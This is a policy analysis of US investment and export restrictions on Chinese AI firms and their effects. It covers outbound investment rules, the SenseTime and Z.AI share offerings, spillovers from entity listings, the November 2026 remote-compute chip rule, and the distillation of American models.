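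The Treasury's draft rule would drop the computation thresholds and prohibit investment in Chinese developers of any AI system, which it calls a "super intelligence system" (WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026)). Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) finds that the definition is broad enough to include agent software, industrial robots, autonomous vehicles and drones. Wiseman and Tang's *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026) reports that the rule would cover only investments above $50,000 and would still exempt purchases of publicly traded stock.

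If the Treasury adopts the draft, it will restrict private investment in practically every Chinese AI firm without naming any of them. The table shows how the present and proposed rules would treat a developer whose model took 10^24 operations to train and has no military or surveillance purpose.

| Status of the developer | Private investment now | Private investment under the draft | Publicly traded shares |
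|---|---|---|---|
| On no list | Allowed with notification | Prohibited | Allowed |
| On the Pentagon's list only | Allowed with notification | Prohibited | Allowed |
| On the Entity List | Prohibited | Prohibited | Allowed |
| On the Chinese Military-Industrial Complex list | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |

### What the Pentagon list does to share prices

In June 2026 the Pentagon named Alibaba and Baidu over alleged ties to China's military, but this did not stop Americans from buying their shares. It imposed no formal sanctions but barred the companies from future Defense Department contracts (Ynetnews' *Pentagon targets Alibaba, Baidu and BYD over alleged China military ties* (2026)). Tech Times' *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026) reported that the ban took effect on 30 June, and that Alibaba denied any military ties and threatened legal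 action.

The bigger risk to the companies is that later rules will refer to the list. Under the draft investment rule, a deal that would otherwise need only notification becomes prohibited if the target or an affiliate is on the list. This adds nothing to the flat ban on investing in AI developers, but it could affect their other businesses. Alibaba's chip company T-Head, for example, might lose private American investors even for ordinary chips. The COINS Act also authorises, but does not require, the president to sanction firms on certain government lists (Covington, 2025). John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' China committee, has called for the named companies to be removed from American stock exchanges (ANI's *Pentagon Updates China Military Firms List; Alibaba, BYD Added* (2026)).

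Investors hardly reacted when the companies were named. Liu's closing prices for five newly named companies imply that their Hong Kong shares fell by an average of 1.0 per cent that day, although two rose. The whole market was weak, so the announcement probably caused less than the full 1 per cent.

A small fall doesn't prove that investors thought the listing harmless, because share prices react only to what is new. If investors already believed that a listing had probability p, then

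fall on the day = (1 − p) × full cost of the listing

Some investors must have expected the announcement, since members of Congress had asked the Pentagon in December to list several companies, including RoboSense, one of the five. If investors had already put the chance of listing at 80 per cent, a fall of 1 per cent would imply a full cost of 5 per cent. Five share prices on one day are too little evidence to establish how much the listing cost, but they suggest that investors didn't expect Alibaba to lose access to American capital soon.

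### SenseTime's delayed share offering

SenseTime is a better test because the securities ban came during its initial public offering (IPO). Yicai Global reported that the company planned to sell 1.5 billion shares in Hong Kong for HK$3.85 to HK$3.99 each and spend 60 per cent of the proceeds on research and development, including chip design. Nine "cornerstone" investors had committed in advance to buy about $450 million of the shares.

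The Treasury put SenseTime on the Chinese Military-Industrial Complex list on 10 December 2021, the day the company expected to price its share offering. SenseTime suspended the offering, refunded small investors and relaunched it on 20 December. It then excluded American investors, citing the "dynamic and evolving nature" of US rules, although it maintained that Americans could still buy and trade the shares (Lung and Li (2021), in *SenseTime restarts its IPO after securing $512 million from cornerstone investors*). By the company's own reading of the law, the exclusion was over-compliance. If SenseTime's entry had the same 60-day delay as CloudWalk's, the purchase ban would not have begun until February 2022.

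Wei (2021) reports in *SenseTime Revives Hong Kong IPO, Sheds Overseas Cornerstone Investors* that five of the nine cornerstone investors left the offering. Four were investment firms such as Pleiad and WT, and the fifth was the Chinese firm GF Fund Management. Their replacements included a Shanghai district's investment company, a Hong Kong science park's venture fund and an eye-care chain. Total commitments rose to $512 million, about two-thirds of the offering.

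The state-owned Mixed-Ownership Reform Fund took $200 million of that, according to China Daily (2021). State money helped fill the gap, but the fund had also been among the original investors, so the government had been prepared to back SenseTime even without the ban.

SenseTime's shares began trading on 30 December, 13 days later than planned. Murdoch and Wu (2021) put the proceeds at $740 million and the company's value at $16.4 billion. The shares were priced at the bottom of the original range, so the company raised HK$210 million (about $27 million) less than it would have at the top. The price might have been that low even without the ban. The shares closed 7.3 per cent higher on the first day, which suggests that there was still demand for them.

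Chinese policy probably reduced SenseTime's offering far more than the American ban did. Verdict reports that the company had already cut its IPO price by 60 per cent during Beijing's crackdown on technology companies. If that figure refers to the total amount sought, SenseTime had once hoped to raise about $1.9 billion, and the crackdown cost it more than a billion dollars before the ban.

SenseTime warned that a lack of American investors might make it harder to raise capital later and reduce trading in its shares (Reuters' *SenseTime relaunches $767m Hong Kong IPO* (2021)). It has nevertheless kept selling new shares:

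| Date | Shares sold | Price per share | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 (IPO) | 1.5 billion | HK$3.85 | HK$5.8 billion |
| August 2025 | 1.67 billion | About HK$1.50 | HK$2.5 billion |
| December 2025 | Up to 1.75 billion | HK$1.80 | Up to HK$3.2 billion |
| April 2026 | 1.7 billion | About HK$1.90 | HK$3.2 billion |

The figures for the later sales come from the law firms Clifford Chance (2025) and Slaughter and May (2026) and from SenseTime's filing with the Hong Kong exchange, HKEX (2025). The three later sales totaled as much as $1.1 billion, more than the IPO raised. SenseTime planned to spend the April money partly on AI infrastructure and generative AI research. But it had to issue about twice as many shares for each dollar as in 2021. The absence of American buyers may explain some of that difference, but a weaker business would have the same effect, and these figures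 don't show how much each contributed.

The case also offers no evidence about advice or contacts from investors. SenseTime was seven years old when the ban arrived and had already raised $5.2 billion in 12 private rounds, so its investors had long since given whatever early help they could.

### Z.AI and the exemption for public shares

Z.AI listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, a year after BIS put it on the Entity List. Americans could not join a private funding round, but they could lawfully buy its shares once trading began because Z.AI, unlike SenseTime, faced no ban on its publicly traded shares.

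It had been unclear whether the exemption covered shares sold in an IPO, since investors agree to buy them before the company is public. Under Treasury guidance issued on 23 December 2025, the exemption applies if the shares change hands after the listing and carry only ordinary minority rights, according to Sidley's *Treasury Clarifies Outbound Investment Regulations with New FAQs on Publicly Traded Securities* (2026). The exemption also covers later sales of the same class of share. The Treasury reversed its position on board seats as well. A shareholder may now have the right to propose a director if similar shareholders have it too, but not the right to appoint one. Simpson Thacher's *New Treasury Guidance Clarifies Publicly Traded Securities Exception to Outbound Rule* (2026) notes that the guidance adopted positions the industry had argued for.

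The outbound rule therefore restricts a Chinese AI firm most while it is private and largely stops restricting its fundraising once it goes public. This gives young firms a reason to list early. That incentive may have influenced Z.AI, though any developer with large computing bills has other reasons to sell shares. A breakdown of who bought the IPO shares would show whether Americans used the exemption.

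### Have American investors withdrawn?

The US Treasury expected 318 notifications a year under the outbound rule, which implies more than 550 in the first 21 months. It received about 100 in that time, or 18 per cent of the forecast, according to its *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). The count covers semiconductors as well as AI.

The rule may have deterred investors. AIMA, a trade association for investment funds, says the rule has "reshaped" how managers invest in Chinese technology, but it says this when introducing a compliance guide and does not present it as a measurement. It is just as plausible that the forecast was too high, that some investors failed to report deals, or that American funds were already leaving because of China's economy and Beijing's treatment of technology companies. The Treasury says it is monitoring unreported and potentially prohibited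 investments.

Researchers could use a difference-in-differences comparison to separate the outbound rule's effect from the wider fall in venture funding. They would compare the change in American funding of Chinese AI start-ups with the change for Chinese biotechnology start-ups, which the rule did not cover before the new draft. The "before" period should end by August 2023, when President Biden announced the restrictions, because investors could have started pulling out then. The comparison would still understate the rule's effect if excitement about AI drew in money that biotechnology did not get.

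A full study would also have to track the money that replaces American investment. The outbound rule doesn't generally bind a Gulf state's investment fund, for example, unless an American controls the fund or knowingly directs a prohibited deal. The October draft would tighten this slightly by requiring American executives at foreign companies to report any notifiable deal they direct. Gulf money could therefore legally replace American money, but the SenseTime case doesn't show how often this happens, because its new cornerstone investors came from mainland China and Hong Kong.

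### Large developers and start-ups

A lack of capital limits a developer's research only if more money would let it do more. More money probably wouldn't make much difference to Alibaba, since the company has a large business to pay for its AI work and Americans can still buy its shares. SenseTime has kept raising hundreds of millions of dollars at a time despite the securities ban. Large Chinese developers complain more about computing power than about money.

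Start-ups are in a weaker position because they have little revenue, can't yet sell shares to the public, and benefit most from an investor's contacts. If the current rule is meant to restrict them, it is badly designed. Apart from firms on government lists and certain uses, it prohibits investment only in developers of the very largest models, the firms that can most easily raise money elsewhere. The October draft would extend the ban to small start-ups generally for the first time, so its effects could be quite different from those seen since 2025.

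Chinese companies might not avoid the limits by moving abroad. The Chinese start-up Manus moved its legal home to Singapore and received money from the American fund Benchmark, and Rhodium Group reports that the Treasury struggled to justify reviewing the deal. The draft would apply based on where a company does most of its business, regardless of its official headquarters. It would also cover companies whose management a Chinese citizen can direct, so a Chinese founder could move the entire business to Singapore and still be unable to take American money.

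## From single firms to a whole sector

A restriction on most of China's AI firms could do much more or much less damage than the estimates for single listed firms suggest. Economists get those estimates by comparing listed firms with unlisted ones, but a listing also affects unlisted firms, and a broad restriction would leave few firms unlisted. On the evidence so far, unlisted Chinese firms seem to lose from their neighbours' listings more often than they gain, so the existing estimates probably understate the early damage from a broad restriction. The effect after several years is harder to predict, because Chinese suppliers would have a larger captive market and Beijing would have had time to retaliate.

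### Why the losses do not multiply

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sector has four equal firms and BIS lists one of them, which loses 10 million yuan in sales. If American suppliers also become wary of its three rivals and each rival loses 4 million, a difference-in-differences comparison with the rivals gives an estimated loss of 10 − 4 = 6 million. If the rivals instead pick up some of the listed firm's customers and gain 3 million each, the estimate is 10 + 3 = 13 million, even though the listed firm lost 10 million in both cases.

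| Invented example, million yuan | Rivals lose 4 | Rivals gain 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Listed firm | −10 | −10 |
| Three unlisted rivals together | −12 | +9 |
| Whole sector | −22 | −1 |
| Reported effect of listing | −6 | −13 |
| Reported effect multiplied by four firms | −24 | −52 |

Both figures in the last row are poor forecasts of what would happen if BIS listed all four firms. In the first case, each firm would probably lose at least 10, because it would suffer from its own listing as well as from suppliers' general wariness, so the total would be 40 or more, not 24. In the second case, 9 of the 10 million that the listed firm lost went to other Chinese firms. If all four were listed, customers would have no unlisted Chinese rival to switch to, so unless they went abroad, the total loss might be nearer 4 than 52.

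To put this more generally, let s be the share of the sector that BIS has listed, L(s) the average change at listed firms and U(s) the average change at unlisted ones. Studies of single listings estimate

L(s) − U(s), with s close to zero

but a forecast for a broad restriction needs L(1). The forecaster has to add back U(s), then work out how a listed firm's losses change as its rivals join it on the list. Economists have made some progress on U(s) and almost none on the rest. Albertson and colleagues acknowledge that their own estimates leave out such economy-wide effects.

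### What a broad restriction would change

When BIS lists one company in a group, its sister companies can take over some of the work. Albertson and colleagues cite He and Lyu, who found that a listing led to more innovation at other firms in the same business group. Engineers can also leave for an unlisted competitor. The listed firms in Albertson and colleagues' data ended up with about 30% fewer staff than their peers, but China lost those people's skills only if nobody else hired them. A broad restriction would prevent most of these shifts of work and staff to other firms. Companies founded after a mass listing would still fall outside it, but a rule based on headquarters would cover them from the start.

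Chinese suppliers would gain a large market all at once, which can matter more than gaining the same orders one developer at a time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company must sell 100,000 chips to recover the cost of designing a new chip, and that each AI developer cut off from American chips would buy 10,000. If five developers are listed, the company has no reason to start the design, but if twelve are, the project is profitable. Most of this shift in demand has already happened for AI chips, because American chip controls apply to the whole country and Beijing itself limits purchases from Nvidia. Listing more developers would therefore add fewer orders for Huawei than for Chinese makers of goods that unlisted developers can still import.

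The Chinese state would presumably do more to help. Hayakawa and Yang's figures imply that a typical publicly traded firm received about 4 million yuan in extra subsidies after it was sanctioned. Doing the same for 1,000 firms would cost about 4 billion yuan, which Beijing could easily afford. But subsidies don't quickly produce experienced engineers or advanced chips, and the firms would be bidding against each other for both. Albertson and colleagues summarise research on Russia which found that unsanctioned firms suffered when the state supported sanctioned ones, partly because banks had less to lend them. Comparing the two groups then makes the sanctioned firms look healthier than they are.

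Firms that expect to be listed next would also act early, for example by switching to Chinese suppliers, and many more firms would expect a listing once half their sector is on the list. Some may try to look harmless instead. Albertson and colleagues mention a study in which companies improved their environmental, social and governance performance after BIS listed others in their sector.

### Losses at firms that BIS did not list

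Cao and colleagues measured several spillovers, meaning effects of a restriction on firms it does not name. They sorted firms into narrow technology fields and counted a field as sanctioned once BIS had listed a firm that ranked in the top tenth of Chinese innovators in that field or held more than a tenth of the field's patents. Forty fields met this test, most of them in electronic communication and measurement. Cao and colleagues then compared unlisted firms in those fields with firms elsewhere that had similar patent histories. The percentages below are converted from their coefficients.

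| Unlisted firms in sanctioned fields | Change in patents |
|---|---|
| All Chinese firms | −6.7% |
| Chinese firms with past American co-inventors | −8.9% |
| Chinese firms without them | No clear change |
| All American firms | No clear change |
| American firms with past Chinese co-inventors | −5.5% |
| American firms without them | +23% |

The 6.7 per cent fall is about two-thirds as large as the fall at listed firms. Unlisted firms greatly outnumber listed ones, so they may account for most of the patents China lost.

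This result also affects the main estimate, because Cao and colleagues compared listed firms with unlisted ones from the same broad sector. If all the unlisted firms had been in sanctioned fields, the true loss at listed firms would be

e^(−0.104 − 0.069) − 1 = −0.159

or 16 per cent instead of 9.9. Only some of them were, so the right figure is probably somewhere in between.

Some of the apparent spillover may come from controls the United States also placed on particular technologies during these years. The split by co-inventor is also a little odd. The separate figures average out to the overall ones only if about four-fifths of the affected firms in each country had a co-inventor in the other. That seems too high for the American firms, so the 23 per cent gain in particular may reflect some other difference between the two groups.

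Unlisted Chinese firms in sanctioned fields also added about three inventors from advanced Asian economies per 100 patents, where the average in the data is about eight. This is better evidence of a turn towards Asian partners than Cao and colleagues found for the listed firms.

The effects extended to neighbouring fields too. A field is downstream of a sanctioned one if its patents cite that field's patents, and upstream if the sanctioned field cites it. Cao and colleagues measured the exposure of downstream fields as

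exposure = citations to sanctioned fields ÷ all citations the field makes

Firms in downstream fields filed about 5 per cent fewer patents for each extra 10 percentage points of exposure to sanctioned fields. Firms in upstream fields filed about 5 per cent more for each extra 10 percentage points in the share of citations they received that came from sanctioned fields. The paper's conclusion reverses the downstream result, apparently by mistake. Neither effect is clear for high-technology or international patents, so the upstream gains may not include many important inventions. If AI were the sanctioned field, chip designers might gain, while companies that apply AI to areas such as medical imaging might lose.

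### How suppliers respond

One likely cause of losses at unlisted Chinese firms is that their American suppliers leave. In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) studied American companies whose Chinese customers BIS had put on the Entity List, the Unverified List or the list of military end users. They compared these suppliers with similar American firms that also exported to China. Over the next three years, the affected suppliers ended 50 to 75 per cent more relationships with Chinese customers that BIS had not targeted, and started 60 to 68 per cent fewer relationships with Chinese customers.

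That is a large change, but smaller than the one Albertson and colleagues describe, in which the suppliers stopped exporting to China altogether. For example, a supplier with 40 Chinese customers might normally drop four and add five over a year, ending with 41. After a listing, it would drop six or seven and add about two, ending with 35 or 36.

The true change may be smaller still. The data come from company filings, websites and news reports, and a supplier may keep a Chinese customer but stop publicizing the relationship. Crosignani and colleagues also left out 17 of 156 cases in which the first listing was not the one that hurt the supplier's share price most. They say including them makes the results noisier but does not change the overall pattern.

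The suppliers did not make up for the lost business elsewhere. They showed no clear gain in customers in the United States or allied countries, and their share prices fell by 2.5 per cent relative to the market's usual pattern. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and together they lost about $130 billion.

Listed Chinese firms adapted better. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same study, found that these firms formed more relationships with Chinese suppliers and that their total number of suppliers did not clearly change. Their existing non-US suppliers also earned more revenue, especially those in US-allied countries. ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, sold more to restricted Chinese firms for several years before the Dutch government limited its exports. However, the number of suppliers doesn't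 show whether the new parts were as good, and Albertson and colleagues' revenue figures suggest that many weren't.

### Why exporters refuse lawful sales

Crosignani and colleagues suggest two reasons why a supplier would drop a customer that BIS has not targeted. BIS may target that customer next, or the customer may resell the goods to a listed firm, for which the American supplier can be liable. Over-compliance of this kind can be perfectly rational. An exporter should sell only if

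profit > cost of checking the customer + probability of a violation × penalty

Suppose a supplier would earn $200,000 from a sale, checking the customer costs $20,000 and the penalty for a violation is $10 million. The sale is worth making if the probability of a violation is below 1.8 per cent. If a vaguer rule raises the cost of checking to $100,000, that threshold falls to 1 per cent, and accidental violations probably become more likely too. Checking costs about the same for a small order as for a large one, so suppliers would tend to drop start-ups before large customers such as Alibaba.

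How many firms a sanction covers and how clearly it identifies them are separate problems. A list of 500 names is broad but easy to search. BIS's suspended Affiliates Rule was much harder to follow because it added up the shareholdings of listed firms. If one listed firm owns 30 per cent of a company and another owns 25 per cent, the rule covers that company, although neither controls it alone. To be sure of complying, an exporter would have to trace the owners of every Chinese customer. The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres is simpler to apply to a customer like Alibaba, whose headquarters is well known. But according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule*, it also covers customers whose ultimate parent is in a restricted country, and it adds together the computing power of linked data centres. Those details will probably make some operators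 turn away customers they could lawfully serve.

Evidence from outside China is similar. *CTRL+EXP+DEL* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, examines the 2014 US limits on exports to Russia. Affected American firms also exported less of other products and sold less to other countries. Caution may partly explain this, but a firm that loses a large market may also be unable to maintain the sales staff and production it needs to serve smaller ones.

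### China's countermeasures

China's strongest reply so far followed the widest American measure, the Affiliates Rule, which BIS published on 29 September 2025. Ten days later, China's Commerce Ministry announced controls on rare earths, including a 50 per cent ownership rule of its own, according to Geopolitechs' *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls*. Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025) reports that a ministry spokesman presented the controls as partly a response to the American rule. In November BIS suspended its rule, and CGTN's *Chinese commerce ministry suspends some export control measures announced on October 9* (2025) reported that China had suspended six of its export control announcements until 10 November 2026.

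The closest thing so far to a mass listing lasted about six weeks. Any forecast of how a broad restriction would affect Chinese AI has to allow for the possibility that Washington would give it up in exchange for concessions.

In mid-2026 Beijing chose narrower targets. In June it added ten American entities, including the drone makers Red Cat and Teal Drones, to its own export control list, according to Thomson Reuters' *China publishes decision adding 10 US entities to export control list* (2026). In August it ordered stricter reviews of drone parts and technology bound for the United States, as the law firm CMS describes in *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime*.

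On 16 October 2026, China proposed controls on exports of AI itself. The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to an existing catalogue. Chan (2026), in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, describes what the draft would ban or restrict, and AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains the exemptions.

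| Treatment under the draft | Examples |
|---|---|
| Export ban | Core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data; AI agents for defence or critical infrastructure |
| Possible restriction | Models with at least 2 trillion parameters or certain world-leading capabilities |
| Simplified licence | Open-source exports; computing centres that Chinese companies run abroad |
| No control | Use through websites, apps or programming interfaces; technology already public through open-source releases or papers |

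Moonshot's K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is above the size threshold, while DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion, is below it. Both companies could keep selling access to foreign customers, so the draft would preserve most of their overseas revenue. It would mainly let Beijing decide when a developer may hand over the technology itself. If the simplified licence applies to new open-weight models, Beijing could also decide when a developer may publish one. Consultation closed on 15 November, but exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day the draft appeared.

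It isn't certain that the draft is retaliation. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* reports that the Commerce Ministry calls it routine and says it is not directed at any country. The ministry also wants to prevent misuse, such as AI systems that write and modify malicious software on their own. Analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) point out that China now exports technology as well as importing it, which would be a reason for such controls even without a dispute with Washington. Whatever the motive, the controls would give Beijing something to bargain with. After BIS announced its data-centre rule in November, the Commerce Ministry warned of further countermeasures, but EconoTimes reported that it did not specify any.

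### Broad rules or short lists

The best argument for broad sanctions is that narrow lists are easy to get around. BIS often lists one company and only later discovers that its subsidiaries can buy the same technology, which gives the group time to stock up. According to Cao and colleagues, BIS listed 68 of Huawei's affiliates outside the United States in 2019, and Crosignani and colleagues note that it was still adding more in April 2022.

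Supporters of wide controls also doubt that narrow ones would make China less determined to replace American technology. *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues that Xi Jinping's drive for self-reliance began before the American chip controls. This is true of government policy, but Chinese developers kept buying Nvidia's chips for as long as they could. A restriction on the whole sector would push reluctant companies to replace American technology, as Beijing had already been asking them to do.

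*Do Export Controls Erode the United States’ Lead—Or Protect It?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, replies to Macchiavelli, one of Crosignani's co-authors. It accepts that controls reduce American companies' sales but argues that their position relative to foreign competitors matters more, so effective controls must also block supply from outside the United States. That is a good argument for getting the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to join in, but a much weaker one for restricting more Chinese firms, because American suppliers would lose more customers to foreign competitors if only they obeyed the longer list.

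The main argument for short lists is cost. *Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025), a report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, another Washington think tank, models a complete end to American chip sales to China. In the first year of the model, American firms lose about $77 billion in sales, while firms in South Korea, the European Union, Taiwan and Japan gain $62 billion and mainland Chinese firms gain only $9 billion. If the model is right, most of the early benefit would go to America's allies rather than to Chinese chipmakers. But it covers only the first year, and Chinese substitutes would take longer to develop.

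Short lists also give Chinese firms a reason to avoid conduct that would get them listed, such as accepting military contracts. That incentive disappears if Washington restricts every Chinese AI firm regardless of what it does.

BIS could address evasion without restricting the whole sector. It could cover the companies that a listed firm controls and publish their names itself, instead of leaving every exporter to trace shareholdings. This would close the most obvious loophole with much less over-compliance, although BIS would need more staff to keep the names up to date. Restricting every Chinese AI firm makes sense mainly if the aim is to slow the whole sector. That would require allied suppliers to take part and Washington to keep the restriction in force after Beijing retaliated, which Washington did not manage with the Affiliates Rule.

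## Access to computing power and the spread of capability

Chinese AI developers need computing power, can learn a lot from stronger American models, and often publish their own models for anyone to download. The US government sharply tightened its control of that computing power in November 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic have been making it harder to learn from their models. Almost nothing stops the Chinese models from spreading once they are published. The best Chinese models will probably arrive some months later than planned, but there is little sign so far that less advanced AI will spread more slowly.

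### Renting chips abroad

Chinese developers have used many American chips without importing them. A company in Malaysia, for example, can buy Nvidia chips, install them in a data centre and rent them out over the internet. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) links to coverage of a New York Times report that a firm called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia. Rented chips also seem to have been vital to Moonshot. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive in developing Moonshot's K3 model.

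Renting was attractive because the chips were hard to buy. Since November 2023 exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even to its offices abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated this requirement in May. A January rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) allowed case-by-case review of sales to China for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, but not for the newer Blackwell generation. A Chinese developer that wanted Blackwell chips therefore had to rent them from a foreign owner.

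### The rule of 19 November 2026

The new rule tries to end this. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP).

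TPP measures how much arithmetic a chip can do. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced it to decide which chips need a licence:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × length of the numbers in bits

The factor of two is there because multiplying and adding count as separate operations. Longer numbers take more work, so the formula gives credit for them, and a chip's TPP is the highest figure it reaches at any length. An H100 can do about 989.5 trillion multiply-and-add steps a second with 8-bit numbers:

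2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832

Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives 757.96, so 757 H100s are just below the threshold and 758 are just above it.

| Nvidia chip | TPP per chip | Most chips below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| H20, a slower chip made for China | 2,368 | 5,067 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 757 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 333 |

Cornelißen gives rounder figures of 750 H100s or 330 B200s.

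The threshold of 757 chips is enough to train a respectable model, though not a leading one. DeepSeek's V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which do the arithmetic for training as fast as H100s. The same run on 757 chips would take about 3,680 hours, or five months. But V3 came out in December 2024, and developers now train much larger models. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that the largest known AI supercomputer in March 2025 had 200,000 H100 and H200 chips. The threshold is less than 0.4 per cent of that. The paper also reports that the performance of the leading machines doubled every nine months, so the threshold will fall further behind unless BIS raises it.

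A developer can't avoid the rule by renting 700 chips in each of ten places and combining them, because the rule adds together data centres that share work over a network. Training one model across several sites would presumably count as sharing work, but each site can answer users' questions with its own copy of the model. The rule therefore probably restricts training more than it restricts serving customers, at least for a developer that can find enough separate companies to rent from.

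BIS controls the chips rather than their rental, which may lie outside current export law. A bill by the Republican congressman Michael Lawler, which has passed the House of Representatives, would extend the law to remote access, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The new rule relies on a threat to data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold. They have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they may "face future export restrictions". The threat is serious because these businesses have to keep buying new chips to stay competitive.

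Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's customers are, unless the buyer is a qualifying company with American headquarters. ABC News reports that BIS considers these countries more likely than most to let chips reach unauthorised users.

It is hard to predict how firmly Washington will enforce these controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. The Treasury secretary had just criticised the Commerce Department for acting late against Megaspeed, and President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China.

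The same rule removed the only American export control written specifically for model weights (trained parameters). The Bureau of Industry and Security had created that control in January 2025 in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, then announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework. The control covered only certain advanced models whose developers keep the weights private. Removing it therefore changed little in practice, since OpenAI and Anthropic have their own reasons not to give their weights to a Chinese rival.

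### Delays at Z.AI and Moonshot

A week after the rule took effect, people familiar with the Chinese developers Z.AI and Moonshot told Reuters that it could delay the companies' next models. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. It missed that date and now hopes to finish by the end of the year, but one source said the rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the interval between its major models to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses all its computing power abroad.

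陳 (2026) reports in *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期* that Moonshot released K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, so the longer interval would delay K4 to mid-2027. Sources say that computing power inside China can't fill the gap. Moonshot has dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, has rented more capacity in Europe, and plans to discuss training on Chinese chips. The European capacity may not help for long, because the rule's threshold applies there too.

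The rule had been in force for only a few days when GLM-5.5 missed its November date, so it can't be the main reason for the delay. One of Reuters' sources blamed the delay partly on American companies' increasingly effective safeguards against copying. Moonshot's twelve-month figure is a forecast for a complete cut-off, which hasn't happened. Both accounts come from unnamed people, and a company running late for ordinary reasons may be glad for people to blame Washington.

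Other evidence does suggest that suppliers are taking the rule seriously. According to 陳, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had asked its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. That looks like over-compliance, or at least great caution, because exporters can still apply for licences. The Business Times reported that Asian data centres were approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand. One index of Nvidia B300 rental prices fell 7 per cent, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in November. The fall is consistent with Chinese customers leaving, although rental prices move for many other reasons.

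Z.AI has released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says GLM-5.4 performs as well as models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If that is right, a developer whose biggest model is delayed falls behind in capability by less than the delay suggests.

### How distillation works

Distillation means training a model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. In the textbook version the student can see the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next word. After "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give Canberra 90 per cent, Sydney 8 per cent and Melbourne 2 per cent. Training adjusts the student to reduce

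loss = −Σ p(w) × ln q(w)

where p(w) is the teacher's probability for the word w, q(w) is the student's, and the sum covers all possible words. The student learns the right answer and also which wrong answers are plausible.

American companies mostly sell access to the text their models produce, not to the probabilities the models assign to each possible next word. A Chinese developer that uses these models to train its own therefore sends them many questions, collects the answers, discards the bad ones (by running the code or checking the arithmetic, for example) and trains on the rest. It can also have the stronger model write exercises or grade the weaker model's answers.

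Distillation saves computing power because the teacher model's developer has already done the trial and error. Suppose a student model solves a type of problem once in 200 attempts. Without a teacher, its developer must generate an average of 200 attempts to get one correct solution for training. If the teacher succeeds half the time, the developer needs an average of only two requests. The student still needs its own basic training, which uses most of the chips, and it can't learn from a model that nobody has released yet. Distillation is therefore very useful for staying close behind a leader but much less useful for overtaking one.

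### How much of the catch-up is distillation?

Chinese developers appear to use distillation widely. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output. 陳 reports that Anthropic said in September it suspected nearly 200 million conversations with its Claude models were for distillation, and named Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI among those responsible. If each conversation contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be about 400 billion. This is under 3 per cent of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek trained V3, but a vast amount for post-training.

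Informed sources disagree about how much distillation explains the progress of Chinese models. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason those models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Anthropic's view was closer to the official's. In July it said that Chinese rivals were quickly catching up through unauthorised distillation and asked for tighter export controls (Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Anthropic sells competing models, so it would gain from such controls. Moonshot, whose interest is equally obvious, denied that K3's performance came from distillation and credited its own architecture.

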